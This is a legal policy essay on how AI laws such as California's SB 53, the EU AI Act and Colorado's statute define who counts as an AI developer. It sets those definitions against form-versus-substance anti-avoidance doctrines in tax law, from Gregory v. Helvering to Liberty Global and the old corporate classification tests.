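# Form versus substance in defining who counts as an AI developer

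## What makes someone an AI developer in law, and how models are changed

In law, an AI developer is the person who bears the main duties under an AI statute, such as documenting a model, testing it or reporting serious incidents. European Union law calls this person a "provider". Legislators mostly identify the developer by technical and commercial facts, such as how much computing power went into training a model, whether someone changed it, and whose name is on the product. These facts are easier to check than the risk a product carries, but they don't always reflect that risk.

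Suppose two firms sell software that ranks job applicants, and both start with the same freely downloadable model. The first firm trains the model further on ten thousand past hiring decisions. This changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. The second firm leaves the weights unchanged. It writes long instructions for the model, connects it to a database of the same past decisions, and adds a program that runs the model several times and keeps the best answer. The two products rank every applicant identically. If the law defines a developer as anyone who alters a model's weights, only the first firm has a developer's duties.

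A law that requires developers to test a model before release must define who counts as a developer, because the duty has to fall on someone before any harm occurs. Tort law can do without such a status because it holds people liable for harm they have already caused. In *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) consider it sensible to regulate "upstream" companies first, since these companies build models from scratch and generally have the resources to take effective measures. But an upstream developer may train its model to refuse requests about chemical weapons, and a downstream developer may then train the refusals away. Placing duties on downstream developers as well would narrow this gap, but it has drawbacks. There are a great many of them, from individuals to large corporations, and they may know too little about the underlying model to judge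 what their changes have done.

Provider status is also expensive, because providers carry the largest share of the duties under the EU's AI Act. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) cites estimates that compliance with the Act can cost as much as €400,000, or raise development costs by up to 17%.

### The triggers in use

California's SB 53 combines training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, with company revenue. The statute, reproduced in the AGORA database of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "frontier developer" as a person who has trained, or begun to train, a broadly capable model using more than 10^26 operations. The heavier duties fall on frontier developers whose revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the preceding year. New York uses the same two triggers,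 according to MultiState's *How States Are Approaching AI Developer Definitions in AI Legislation*. The EU sets one compute threshold for its most demanding tier of models and another for companies that modify someone else's model. Unlike compute, revenue does not depend on the choice of training method.

The EU AI Act's basic definition of a provider, in Article 3(3), covers anyone who develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under their own name or trademark, whether or not they charge for it (reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 25*). A company that contracts out all the training can therefore be the provider. A company also can't avoid the definition by never offering its model separately, because, according to the law firm CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, a model is also placed on the market when a system that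 uses it is. Both hiring firms are providers of an AI system under this definition, since each sells one under its own name, but only the first might also be responsible for a new model.

Someone who did not build a high-risk system, such as hiring software, can later become its provider. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, a consolidated text of July 2026, lists three ways this can happen: putting one's name or trademark on the system, making a "substantial modification" to it, or changing the intended purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. Branding requires no engineering, and a change of purpose may require little more than new sales material. Retraining, by contrast, may not make someone a provider. As *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) points out, it is a substantial modification only if the original provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity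 assessment, the check that a high-risk system undergoes before sale. Whether the same retraining creates a new provider can therefore depend on what the original provider documented in that assessment.

Once a new provider takes over, the original provider no longer counts as the provider of that particular system. It must still give the new provider technical documentation, information about known failure modes and some technical access, unless it clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. Yew and colleagues think this gives original providers an incentive to describe the intended purpose narrowly, so that customers who use the system for anything else take on the provider's duties.

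Colorado's definition is broader still. Its governor signed S.B. 26-189 on 14 May 2026, replacing a 2024 act that never took effect. The new statute covers automated technology for consequential decisions about people and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026). Another firm, Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), reports that a developer is anyone doing business in the state who develops, sells, leases or licenses such technology, which includes a reseller with no engineers. The definition also covers anyone doing business there who builds a component meant for such technology, or who deliberately makes a material change that brings a system within the statute.

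### How developers make and change models

A trained model consists of its weights and its architecture, the plan of calculations that uses those weights to turn an input into an output. During training, a program adjusts the weights whenever the model's answers are wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes a model, such as GPT-5, from the system around it, such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access. Developers can change what a product does by changing either the model or the system around it.

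| Technique | What the developer does | Effect on weights |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Trains a new model on huge amounts of general data, for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips | Creates them |
| Fine-tuning | Trains an existing model further, on chosen examples or by rewarding good answers | Changes them |
| Adapter | Trains a small set of extra weights and attaches it to the original model | Adds new ones, leaves the old ones alone |
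| Distillation | Trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" | Changes the student's, leaves the teacher's alone |
| Merging | Combines the weights of two or more models by arithmetic, for example by averaging them | Produces a new set without training |
| Prompting | Writes instructions that the model receives with each request | None |
| Retrieval | Finds relevant documents in a database and adds them to the request | None |
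| Harness | Builds software around the model, such as tools, memory and repeated attempts | None |
| Extra computation at the time of use | Lets the model reason for longer, or draws many answers and selects one | None |

The line between model and system is less settled than it appears in the table. For *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers and reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found that definitions were often ambiguous about this boundary. They propose that a model consists of its architecture and any component made of trained parameters. This puts adapters inside the model, and prompts and retrieval databases outside it. A safety filter is part of the model if it was trained, but not if it was written as a fixed list of rules. By this test, the first hiring firm changed a model and the second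 built a system. Williams and colleagues instead define a "downstream developer" as anyone who modifies another's model by fine-tuning, "scaffolding" (another word for a harness) or other techniques, which covers both firms.

Some techniques fit badly with any legal test based on compute or changed weights. Merging models produces new weights with almost no computation, so a test based on changed weights covers it but one based on compute may not. Distillation doesn't change the teacher model, and the student model's developer may need very little data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from state-of-the-art models. It also finds that since January 2025, capability gains have come increasingly from post-training, which includes fine-tuning, and from computation at the time of use, rather than from larger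 models alone. A count of training operations can include fine-tuning, as California's does, but not computation after training ends.

When a customer chooses how a model will change and the model's owner carries out the change, a statute that refers only to the person who "modifies" the model leaves open which of them it means. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) describes an arrangement in which the customer prepares the data and pays a fee, the owner runs the fine-tuning on its own machines, and the customer never receives the weights. Preparing the data can take a lot of work. For the legal assistant CoCounsel, a team of lawyers, domain experts and engineers spent six months refining a set of about 30,000 legal questions.

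### Form and substance, avoidance and evasion

Lawyers use "form" for the outward features a definition relies on, such as a signature, a number of operations or an altered weight, and "substance" for what the arrangement does in practice. Under a form-based test of developer status, the first hiring firm is a developer because it changed the weights. A functional test depends on what a person does or what results from it. If the test is the behaviour of the finished product, either both firms are developers or neither is. Courts can also reason functionally. In the AlienChat case in China, which Sun and colleagues discuss, a court convicted the developers of a chatbot application of producing obscene material. It blamed them rather than the underlying model because components they had added to the system drew out the behaviour.

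Evasion breaks the law, as when a company trains a model above a compute threshold and reports a figure below it. Avoidance satisfies the law's wording but defeats its purpose, as when a company stops training just under the threshold and obtains the same capability in ways the threshold does not count. Yew and colleagues write about "avoision", conduct on the border between the two, and catalogue only strategies that comply with the letter of the AI Act, run against its intent and make economic sense. In one precedent they cite, seed producers responded to EU regulation of genetically modified organisms by turning to radiation and mutagenic chemicals, which gave crops similar qualities without making them "genetically modified" in the technical sense.

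For AI, they similarly predict that a company that wants to avoid "substantial modification" may steer a model with prompts instead of fine-tuning it, even where the effect is the same. (They describe fine-tuning as training a network's last layer, but fine-tuning can adjust every weight.) This is a hypothesis about incentives, and writing in 2025, they found little documentation of companies avoiding the AI Act in practice.

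Motive makes the label harder to apply. The second hiring firm may have chosen prompts because they were cheaper, without reading the statute. Applicants are no better protected when the firm's motive is innocent. But a judge who can disregard only arrangements meant to defeat the law would have no ground to act against this firm, and the definition would be at fault.

### Rules and standards

A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule, because the legislature fixes its content in advance. A ban on driving at an excessive speed is a standard, because a court decides afterwards what speed was excessive for the road and weather. Louis Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) compares the two by cost. Rules usually cost more to write, because someone has to work out the right answer beforehand. Standards cost more each time a person seeks advice on what to do and each time a court or regulator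 applies them. Because the writing happens once and the other costs recur, a rule becomes more economical as the situation it covers becomes more common.

A simple version of the comparison fits on one line. Let *D* be the extra cost of writing the rule, *n* the number of people who need advice, *a* the saving for each of them, *m* the number of enforcement cases and *e* the saving in each case. The rule is cheaper when

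*D* < *n* × *a* + *m* × *e*.

In a hypothetical example, a rule costs $2 million more to write than a standard, but saves $10,000 per firm in advice and $100,000 per enforcement case. With 20 firms and two cases, the rule saves $400,000, so the standard is cheaper overall. With 1,000 firms and ten cases, the rule saves $11 million and is the cheaper choice. Kaplow adds that people who can find out cheaply how a rule applies to them are more likely to act on its content than people who must guess what a court will later decide.

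For AI, this reasoning supports different approaches for different companies. Few companies train the very largest models, so a regulator could perhaps judge them one at a time under a standard. Many companies modify models, and a fixed number would save them a good deal of legal advice. The saving depends on the rule lasting, however. If a compute figure goes out of date within two years, the legislature incurs *D* again. California has planned for revision by requiring its Department of Technology to reassess the definitions every year from 2027. The department must consider, among other things, whether a company can tell before training that the law will cover it, how simple that determination is, and whether outsiders can verify it.

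A rule tells firms in advance exactly where the line is, which also helps firms trying to avoid the law. A rule can be overinclusive, covering a harmless model that took a lot of computation, and underinclusive, missing a dangerous one that took little. A standard makes it harder for firms avoiding the law to be sure they are safe, but honest firms face the same uncertainty.

Both rules and standards can be based on either form or function. A threshold of 10^26 operations is a form-based rule, while a fixed score on a named test of hacking ability would be a functional rule. Article 51 of the AI Act sets a functional standard, covering models with "high impact capabilities" as judged by appropriate technical tools. Recital 97 comes close to a form-based standard, since it recognizes that a developer may modify or fine-tune a general-purpose model into a new one but gives no figure for how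 much change that takes. The European Commission later supplied a figure in guidelines. A legislature worried about avoidance must therefore decide both what to measure and when to specify the cutoff.

Tax and securities lawyers have faced both decisions since the 1930s. We can compare their cases with one another and with those now arising in AI law by asking what line the law drew, how people got around it, how legislators, judges or regulators responded, and what burdens the response imposed, including on firms that weren't trying to avoid the law.

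## Gregory v. Helvering and the economic substance test in tax law

The economic substance doctrine allows an American court to refuse a tax benefit when a transaction meets the wording of the tax code but achieves nothing apart from the tax saving. Lawyers trace it to *Gregory v. Helvering*, a Supreme Court case about a company that existed for six days.

### The six-day company

Evelyn Gregory owned all the shares of the United Mortgage Corporation, which held 1,000 shares in Monitor Securities. By 1928 United could have sold those Monitor shares at a large profit. As the appeals judge Learned Hand explained in *Helvering v. Gregory* (1934), United would have paid tax on that profit, and Gregory would have paid a surtax on the dividend when she took the money out.

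The Revenue Act of 1928 seemed to offer her a cheaper route. A shareholder owed no tax on receiving stock "in pursuance of a plan of reorganization". The definition of a reorganization included a company's transfer of some of its assets to a second company, provided that the first company or its shareholders controlled the second one immediately afterwards. The Supreme Court's *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935) sets out what she did:

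1. On 18 September 1928 she had the Averill Corporation formed in Delaware.
2. On 21 September United transferred its Monitor shares to Averill, and Averill issued all of its own shares to Gregory.
3. On 24 September she dissolved Averill and received the Monitor shares, its only assets.
4. She sold them immediately for $133,333.33.

Gregory subtracted $57,325.45 from the sale price as the part of her original investment allocated to the Monitor shares, and reported a capital gain of $76,007.88. The Commissioner of Internal Revenue treated the entire sale price as a dividend from United and demanded another $10,678.16 in tax, about 8% of the price.

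Gregory won at first, before the Board of Tax Appeals. Steenhagen (1932) wrote for the Board in *Gregory v. Commissioner* that Averill had issued shares, held property and distributed it, as companies do, and that Congress had not left the Commissioner to decide which corporations to recognize. The Board thought a statute "so meticulously drafted" should be read literally.

Hand reversed the decision, although he accepted much of this. He wrote that people may arrange their affairs to pay as little tax as possible, and that Gregory's motive was irrelevant if the exemption covered what she had done. He also agreed that a more detailed statute leaves judges less room for interpretation. But he argued that a sentence can mean more than its separate words, "as a melody is more than the notes". Congress had written the exemption to let people in business combine or divide their holdings without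 being taxed, since their money stayed in the venture. The exemption therefore presupposed a change made for reasons connected with the business, but Averill had no business and the transfer did not serve United's.

Hand refused to treat every step as a nullity, as the Commissioner had wanted. He accepted that Averill was a real corporation, that ownership of the shares passed to it, and that Gregory became its shareholder. The steps' only defect was that they were not what the statute meant by a "reorganization". The Supreme Court affirmed on similar grounds. It asked whether what Gregory did, apart from her tax motive, was "the thing which the statute intended", and found a conveyance of shares disguised as a reorganization.

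Judges still disagree about how far this reasoning extends. On a narrow reading, the courts interpreted one word in one statute. On a broad reading, they may set aside any arrangement that satisfies the code's wording but has no purpose except to save tax. The difference matters for defining an AI developer. Under the narrow reading, a judge can ask what Congress or a state legislature meant by "develops", much as Hand asked about "reorganization", but would find it much harder to interpret a threshold of 10^26 operations as covering a model trained with 9 × 10^25.

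### Westminster and Ramsay

Britain's highest court took the opposite approach a few months later, in a case cited by the date of its law report, 1936. The Duke of Westminster paid a gardener £3 a week. In calculating his income for surtax, he could deduct annual payments made under a deed but not household wages. So he signed a deed promising the gardener £1 18s a week for seven years, in recognition of past service, whether or not the gardener kept working for him. The gardener was told by letter that he was free to claim full wages as well, but that the Duke expected him to be content with enough extra to bring him up to his old pay.

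The House of Lords allowed the deduction by four votes to one. The deed created a real obligation, which would have bound the Duke even if the gardener had left the next day, and the majority would not set aside the parties' legal rights in favour of the "substance". Lord Atkin, dissenting, thought the deed and the letter together amounted to an agreement about wages. Lord Tomlin's remark that everyone is entitled to order his affairs so as to reduce his tax became the standard defence of tax planning in Britain. Hand had written almost the same thing the year before but still ruled against Gregory, because he also considered the purpose of the exemption.

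The Lords changed course in *W. T. Ramsay Ltd v. Inland Revenue Commissioners*, decided in 1981 and reported in 1982. Ramsay had made a capital gain on a farm and bought a ready-made scheme to produce a matching loss. It acquired another company and made it two equal loans at 11% interest, on terms that let the lender lower one rate if the other rose by the same amount. Ramsay then cut one rate to zero and raised the other to 22%. The 22% loan became more valuable, and Ramsay sold it at a profit that it claimed was exempt from tax. Its shares in the borrower lost about as much value, and it set that loss against the gain on the farm.

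Apart from the promoters' fees, Ramsay ended up roughly where it had started. Lord Wilberforce accepted that *Westminster* required a court to respect genuine documents, but held that the court could consider them together when the parties had always meant to carry out the whole plan. Taken together, the steps produced neither a gain nor a loss. In *Barclays Mercantile v. Mawson* (2004), the Lords explained *Ramsay* as a method of reading statutes in which a court works out what a provision is meant to cover, then asks whether the transaction, viewed realistically, falls within it. Hand had taken a similar approach in *Gregory* seventy years earlier.

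### Joining the steps of a deal

Under the step transaction doctrine, American courts can treat the formally separate steps of a plan like Ramsay's as a single transaction and tax the result. Judges use three tests, which differ in how closely the steps must be connected.

Suppose a tax exempts gifts of up to $10,000 from one person to another and takes 40% of anything above that. A mother would owe $8,000 if she gave her son $30,000 directly. Instead, she gives $10,000 each to her son, her brother and a neighbour. A week later, the brother and the neighbour each pass their $10,000 to the son, as she had asked. She gives her brother $10,000 every year anyway. On paper, none of these gifts is taxable.

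| Test | What the court asks | Result here |
|---|---|---|
| Binding commitment | Were the parties legally obliged to take the later steps when they took the first? | The brother and neighbour made no enforceable promise, so the gifts stay separate and the tax is zero |
| End result | Did the parties intend all the steps from the start as parts of one plan to reach the final outcome? | She planned for her son to receive $30,000, so the tax is $8,000 |
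| Mutual interdependence | Would a step have been pointless without the others? | The neighbour's gift would have been, but the brother's would not, so she gave her son $20,000 and the tax is $4,000 |

The binding commitment test is the most predictable of the three and the easiest to avoid, since the parties only have to avoid signing anything. The end result test covers the most transactions, but it depends on evidence of what the parties intended. Courts have often treated one satisfied test as enough to combine the steps, so a taxpayer can't rely on the most lenient test. Similar questions would arise if an AI company split one large training run among several affiliates, each staying below a compute threshold.

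### Section 7701(o)

Congress wrote the economic substance doctrine into the tax code in 2010, as section 7701(o). One reason was a 2004 decision in which the Court of Federal Claims said that using the doctrine to defeat "mere compliance with the Code" would violate the separation of powers. An appeals court vacated that decision, but Congress still worried that other judges would follow the lower court's reasoning, according to an article the Tenth Circuit cited in *Liberty Global, Inc. v. United States of America* (2026).

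Under section 7701(o), a transaction has economic substance only if, apart from its effects on federal income tax, it changes the taxpayer's economic position "in a meaningful way" and the taxpayer has "a substantial purpose" for entering into it. Before 2010, some courts accepted either condition alone.

The test applies only to a transaction "to which the economic substance doctrine is relevant". Courts must decide whether the doctrine is relevant as if Congress had never enacted the section. Congress wrote the test into the statute but left its scope to the earlier cases, in which no court had used the word "relevant". In 2010, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) declined to publish a list of transactions to which the doctrine does not apply.

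A taxpayer who fails the economic substance test owes the unpaid tax plus a penalty of 20% of that tax, or 40% if the taxpayer did not adequately disclose the transaction. *Tax Court Addresses Economic Substance and Disclosure Penalties in Micro-Captive Case* (2025) reports that the penalty is one of strict liability, so it applies whatever the taxpayer intended. A careful legal opinion obtained in good faith is no defence.

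### Patel and Liberty Global

In *Patel v. Commissioner*, decided on 12 November 2025, the Tax Court examined for the first time when the codified doctrine applies. The Patels had used a micro-captive, a small insurance company that a business owner sets up to insure the business. The business deducts the premiums, and the insurer can choose to pay no tax on them. All the court's judges reviewed the opinion and agreed that a court must decide whether the doctrine is relevant before applying the two conditions. Tax Controversy 360's *Tax Court confirms codified economic substance doctrine requires threshold relevancy determination* (2025) quotes the court's statement that this decision "is not coextensive with the two-part test". The judges decided relevance by looking at how earlier courts had treated the provision at issue.

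The Patels still lost, because the court found that the doctrine was relevant and that their arrangement lacked economic substance. It upheld the 40% penalty because taxpayers must disclose the transaction when they file the return, not later. In May 2026 the Tax Court also approved 40% penalties against Curtis Kadau, the owner of a metal coating business who had used micro-captives, according to Bloomberg Law's *Microcaptive Case Warrants Harsher Tax Penalties, Court Says* (2026).

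*Liberty Global* is a harder case, because the company exploited a gap between two technical rules. A 2017 tax act made American owners pay tax each year on certain profits of the foreign companies they control, but only if they still owned the company on the last day of its tax year. The act also let American companies deduct some dividends from foreign companies. Under older rules, part of the gain on selling a foreign company can count as a dividend, up to that company's recorded earnings.

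In December 2018, Liberty Global, an American telecommunications company with a British parent, carried out a four-step plan called "Project Soy" over four days. The first three steps were internal changes to the shares, debts and legal form of its Belgian subsidiaries, which produced $4.8 billion of recorded earnings. In the fourth, on 28 December, a Liberty affiliate sold its interest in the Belgian business to the British parent at a gain of $2.4 billion. Liberty could call the entire gain a dividend and deduct it because of the new earnings. Those earnings also escaped the annual tax because no American owner remained on 31 December. Liberty sued for a refund of almost $110 million.

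The Treasury had tried to close the gap with a regulation in 2019, but the trial judge held it invalid because the Treasury had not first invited public comment. The government then relied on section 7701(o). Liberty admitted that the first three steps did not meaningfully change its economic position and served no substantial purpose other than tax. It argued only that the doctrine was not relevant.

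A divided Tenth Circuit ruled against Liberty on 21 April 2026. McElroy, Forst and colleagues, in *Tenth Circuit Upholds Controversial Application of the Economic Substance Doctrine*, describe the ruling as the first federal appeals decision on the codified doctrine. The majority held that the doctrine is relevant when taxpayers use the code's provisions mechanically to obtain a benefit that Congress did not intend. Liberty also argued that its steps included ordinary business choices, such as forming a corporation, which Congress had meant to leave alone. The judges answered that they should examine Project Soy as a whole, because otherwise advisers would protect any scheme by including an ordinary transaction in it.

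Judge Eid, dissenting, read *Gregory* narrowly. In her account, courts had used the doctrine to interpret words that refer to economic reality, such as "reorganization", "indebtedness", "owner" and "loss". It had no role where a provision depended on something else, such as the date of a sale. She relied on *Cottage Savings* (1991), in which the Supreme Court let a taxpayer claim losses from a transaction that was meant to produce them and barely changed the taxpayer's economic position, because the losses were real. The government conceded that it would have taxed the Belgian earnings if Liberty's affiliate had sold on the last day of the year. Eid asked how the same earnings could be artificial on 28 December and real on 31 December. She thought Congress had made a drafting error and that it was Congress's job to correct it.

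Her objection to the majority's test has some force. A court applying that test must know what Congress intended. That was easy in this case because Liberty never argued that Congress had wanted this result, but other taxpayers will. Her own test, however, would stop courts from applying the doctrine to the kind of line that planners find easiest to use, a date or number with no economic meaning of its own. Most compute thresholds for AI developers are lines of this kind.

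On 17 August 2026 the full Tenth Circuit declined to rehear *Liberty Global v. United States* (2026). Three of its twelve judges voted for a rehearing, and Eid considers *Patel* to support her. The two courts conflict in part. The trial judge in *Liberty Global* had said relevance was not a separate question, and the Tax Court expressly disagreed. The Tenth Circuit majority called that dispute a "red herring", since the trial judge had in any case found that Congress did not intend Liberty's benefit. The Tax Court follows the appeals court that would hear the taxpayer's appeal, so a company in Colorado may now face a different threshold from one in Texas.

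### Britain's general anti-abuse rule

The British Parliament supplemented *Ramsay* with a general anti-abuse rule in the Finance Act 2013, which covers the main taxes on income, companies, capital gains and inheritance. The rule applies only if two conditions are met. First, a tax advantage must have been one of the main purposes of the arrangement, which would be true of much normal tax planning. Second, the arrangement must have been abusive, meaning that it "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action" under the tax provisions involved. A tribunal considers whether the result fits the policy behind those provisions, whether the steps were contrived or abnormal, and whether the taxpayer was exploiting a shortcoming in the law.

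Lawyers call this the double reasonableness test. To rule against the taxpayer, a judge must find the arrangement unreasonable and also conclude that no informed person could reasonably disagree. The tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), has the burden of proof.

HMRC must also consult an advisory panel of outside experts before it uses the rule. Three members give an opinion on whether the taxpayer's course of action was reasonable. The opinion is not binding, but a tribunal must take it into account, along with HMRC guidance that the panel has approved. In its first published opinion, in 2017, the panel rejected a scheme in which a company rewarded employees with gold bullion that they promptly sold for cash. Since 2016, a taxpayer who loses under the rule can face a penalty of 60% of the tax involved, which is harsher than the American penalty. Unlike the American penalty, HMRC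 can impose it only after the panel has reviewed the case and only for arrangements that no reasonable person would defend.

These safeguards have drawbacks, since a narrow test lets some avoidance through and a panel takes time. Loutinsky (2021) finds in *Gladwellian Taxation* that general rules depend heavily on how judges interpret them and that legislatures often have to rewrite them. Loutinsky's main example is Canada, whose parliament strengthened its rule again in 2024 by adding a penalty and a provision on economic substance.

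### The case for a standard behind the rules

The best argument for doctrines of this kind comes from David Weisbach, a tax scholar at the University of Chicago, in *Formalism in the Tax Law* (1999). He starts from Kaplow's point that rules are worth writing for common situations. Drafters in most fields can therefore ignore odd cases, but tax drafters can't, because taxpayers read the rules and look for such cases. A transaction that nobody had a business reason to enter becomes common once it saves money. The code grows as drafters add exceptions and planners design new transactions at the edge of each one.

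A standard can interrupt this process. The drafter writes a short rule for ordinary transactions and relies on the standard for unusual ones, so most people need to read only the short rule. In *Double Blind Lawmaking and Other Comments on Formalism in the Tax Law*, a reply to Weisbach, Levmore notes this link between standards and simplicity, and also that anti-abuse rules work in only one direction. The government can use such a rule to set aside the taxpayer's chosen form, but a taxpayer who chose an expensive form by mistake can't use it to get a refund.

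The aftermath of *Gregory* gives Weisbach some support. While the case was still in the courts, Congress responded to such schemes by repealing the exemption Gregory had used. Companies with good business reasons to divide also lost the exemption, and Congress did not restore a version of it until 1951. *Liberty Global* also gives him some support, because the government's attempt to fix the gap with a new rule failed on procedural grounds, leaving only the standard.

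### Objections and evidence

The most common complaint about the economic substance doctrine is uncertainty. Crowell & Moring's *Documenting Business Purpose After IRS 10th Circ. Win* reports that tax examiners began to raise the doctrine more often without clear guidance about when it was relevant. Since 2022, they had not needed an executive's approval to raise it. The law firm's title suggests that the doctrine burdens honest companies, which have to record their reasons for a deal in case an examiner later asks. The firms making this complaint have an interest in it because they advise the affected companies. But the concern extends beyond tax shelters, because the tax code often lets people choose a form for its tax treatment. A company can fund itself with debt or with shares, and many businesses can choose how they are classified for tax purposes.

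Critics also say that the results are uneven. It isn't obvious why the taxpayer in *Cottage Savings* could choose when to take a loss while Liberty could not choose when to sell. Choi (2019), in *The Substantive Canons of Tax Law*, blames the way courts have stated the doctrines, as lists of factors about the taxpayer's conduct that leave out the statute at issue. Some judges consider the statute anyway and others don't. Choi would treat the doctrines as presumptions about how to read a tax statute, which would bring them back towards Hand's approach. However, *Corporate Shams*, a 2012 statistical study of court decisions by Joshua Blank and Nancy Staudt, found that a century of opinions marked the boundary between planning and abuse more consistently than scholars had supposed.

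Uncertainty matters more when a penalty follows automatically. The American Forest & Paper Association, one of the trade associations supporting Liberty's request for a rehearing, argued that companies relying in good faith on express provisions could face strict-liability penalties without fair notice, according to Crowell & Moring's *Amici Rally Behind Liberty Global*. The Tenth Circuit's opinion imposed no penalty. A taxpayer can also halve the penalty by disclosing the transaction, which gives the IRS useful information. But a company that thinks its deal is routine has no reason to disclose it, because it doesn't suspect that the doctrine might apply.

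The last objection concerns who makes the law. Nielsen (2021), in *Textualism Without Tax Shelters*, describes judges who increasingly reject or limit anti-abuse doctrines on the grounds that people should be able to rely on the text of a statute. This objection has been weaker in the United States since 2010, because the statute now includes the doctrine, but it still applies to disputes over when the doctrine is relevant. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance (2026), in a brief for another case, argues that fair notice and the separation of powers both require clear limits on this. A legislature that wants to include such a doctrine in an AI statute could avoid much of this dispute by stating the purpose of each definition and the kinds of arrangement it means to exclude.

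There is little evidence of how much avoidance these rules prevent. Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation projected in 2010 that section 7701(o) and its penalties would raise about $4.5 billion over ten years, but that was a forecast. In Britain, HMRC's estimates of the tax lost to avoidance fell during the 2010s. The fall can't all be attributed to the general anti-abuse rule, because Parliament introduced several other measures during the same period, including a power from 2014 to demand disputed tax before a case is decided. The number of cases is also a poor measure, since a rule that deters people well produces few of them. The cost to legitimate business is just as hard to measure, because there is no public record of the deals that cautious lawyers talk their clients out of.

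## How US tax law tried and dropped a functional test for corporations

Courts apply the economic substance doctrine to transactions, but deciding who is an AI developer is a question of status. The closest question in tax law is which businesses count as corporations. An American corporation normally pays tax on its profits, and its shareholders pay tax again on their dividends. A partnership pays no income tax itself. Its partners report its profits on their own returns and can often deduct its losses. For about sixty years, the government classified businesses that had not formally incorporated by how closely they resembled a corporation, and then it let most of them choose how to be classified.

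### A golf club and a clinic

Congress had defined "corporation" to include "associations", without defining that term. *Morrissey v. Commissioner*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 1935, eleven months after *Gregory*, concerned a trust that developed land in Los Angeles. The trustees built a golf course, sold building lots and issued transferable shares, which 920 people held by the end of 1923. Shareholders were not liable for the trust's debts, and their votes were only advisory.

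The trustees argued that theirs was an ordinary trust because the shareholders did not control it. The same argument had succeeded for the years 1921 to 1923, when the Treasury treated control by the beneficiaries as decisive. Under that test, a business could avoid corporate tax by denying its investors a real vote. The Treasury changed its regulations in 1924, and the Supreme Court upheld the change.

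The Court held that an association must resemble a corporation but need not be identical to one. The trust did not need directors or by-laws if the trustees and the trust deed served the same functions. The Court identified five corporate features in a trust set up to run a business: a continuing body held the property, management was centralized, the business survived an owner's death, owners could transfer their shares without disrupting it, and their liability was limited. The test was functional because it compared how the trust operated with how a corporation operates. But the Court did not say how many features were enough or how much weight to give each one.

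The IRS at first favoured a broad definition of a corporation, because corporate status usually meant more tax. Then Congress gave corporations favourable tax treatment for pension plans, so some professionals began to want corporate status. In 1948 Arthur Kintner and his colleagues at a Montana clinic dissolved their partnership, formed an association and created a pension plan. In *Kintner v. United States* (1952), Kintner sued for the return of $780.13 in tax, and an appeals court ruled in 1954 that the association counted as a corporation. In 1956 the IRS called such groups partnerships "in substance", but it later went back to the usual tests.

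In 1960 it issued what lawyers call the Kintner regulations, to make corporate status harder to obtain. They set aside features that partnerships and corporations share, such as having a profit motive, and left four:

- **Continuity of life:** the death, bankruptcy or departure of a member does not dissolve the organization.
- **Centralized management:** a group smaller than the whole membership has continuing, exclusive authority to run the business.
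- **Limited liability:** no member is personally liable for the organization's debts.
- **Free transfer of interests:** members can sell their full membership, including any say in management, without the others' consent.

A business counted as a corporation only if it had more than two of the four corporate features, so a business with exactly two was a partnership. State law largely determined whether a business had these features, and they varied in importance. In *Kurzner v. United States* (1969), the Fifth Circuit described limited liability as economically significant and the other features as merely formal.

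### From resemblance to counting

The regulations were written with doctors in mind, but they also suited people selling tax shelters, who wanted partnership status so that investors could deduct losses. In *Larson v. Commissioner* (1976), the U.S. Tax Court considered two limited partnerships. In a limited partnership, a general partner runs the business and is liable for its debts, while limited partners risk only the money they invest.

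One of the partnerships owned student apartments in California. Its limited partners contributed $95,000. The general partner, a small company called GHL, contributed only the right to buy the building, a right recorded at zero on the partnership's books. The partnership began business in December 1968 and reported a loss of $91,595 for that year. The IRS argued that the partnership had all four corporate features, while the investors argued that it had none.

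The Tax Court found two corporate features: GHL controlled the management, and the investors could sell their interests. But GHL's bankruptcy would legally dissolve the partnership, even if the investors then formed a new one and kept the apartments open. GHL was also liable for the debts, although its capital and surplus never reached $50,000. The judges said that if they could have weighed the features, they would have been inclined to classify the partnership as a corporation. They blamed the regulations' "thumb upon the scales" and counted the features instead. The court had originally ruled for the IRS in *Larson v. Commissioner* (1975), but it withdrew that opinion 17 days later.

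The IRS tried twice to repair the test, according to *The Taxation of Domestic Limited Liability Companies and Limited Partnerships* (Hamill, 1995). In January 1977 it proposed to consider all the facts and circumstances, but withdrew the plan after the oil, property and housing industries protested. In 1980 it proposed to tax as a corporation any business whose members all had limited liability under local law. This would not have affected partnerships like GHL's, which had one member who was liable on paper. The IRS withdrew that plan too, after critics objected that it would disrupt equipment leasing and foreign ventures.

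Congress dealt with the tax shelters without changing the definition of a corporation. In 1986 it stopped investors from deducting losses from the shelters against their salaries, a change Hamill credits with shutting down the industry. In 1987 it made most publicly traded partnerships pay tax as corporations.

### Scoring a limited liability company

The limited liability company, or LLC, protected all its owners from its debts, as a corporation does, while passing the partnership test. Hamill, in *The Story of LLCs*, traces it to Hamilton Brothers Oil, a Denver exploration firm that had used Panamanian companies with both advantages and wanted an American equivalent. Its adviser, Frank Burke, drafted a statute. Alaska's legislature failed to pass it in 1975 and 1976, but Wyoming's enacted it in 1977.

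Because the LLC would have limited liability, the drafters made sure it lacked two of the other features. They copied a partnership's rules on dissolution and transfer, and they did not let members change them. Lawyers called such statutes "bullet proof". The IRS's *Rev. Rul. 88-76* (1988) applied the test to a Wyoming property company, "M", which had 25 members:

| Feature | M's arrangements | Present? |
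|---|---|---|
| Continuity of life | A member's death, retirement or bankruptcy dissolved the company unless all the others agreed to continue | No |
| Centralized management | Three members managed the company | Yes |
| Limited liability | No member or manager was liable for its debts | Yes |
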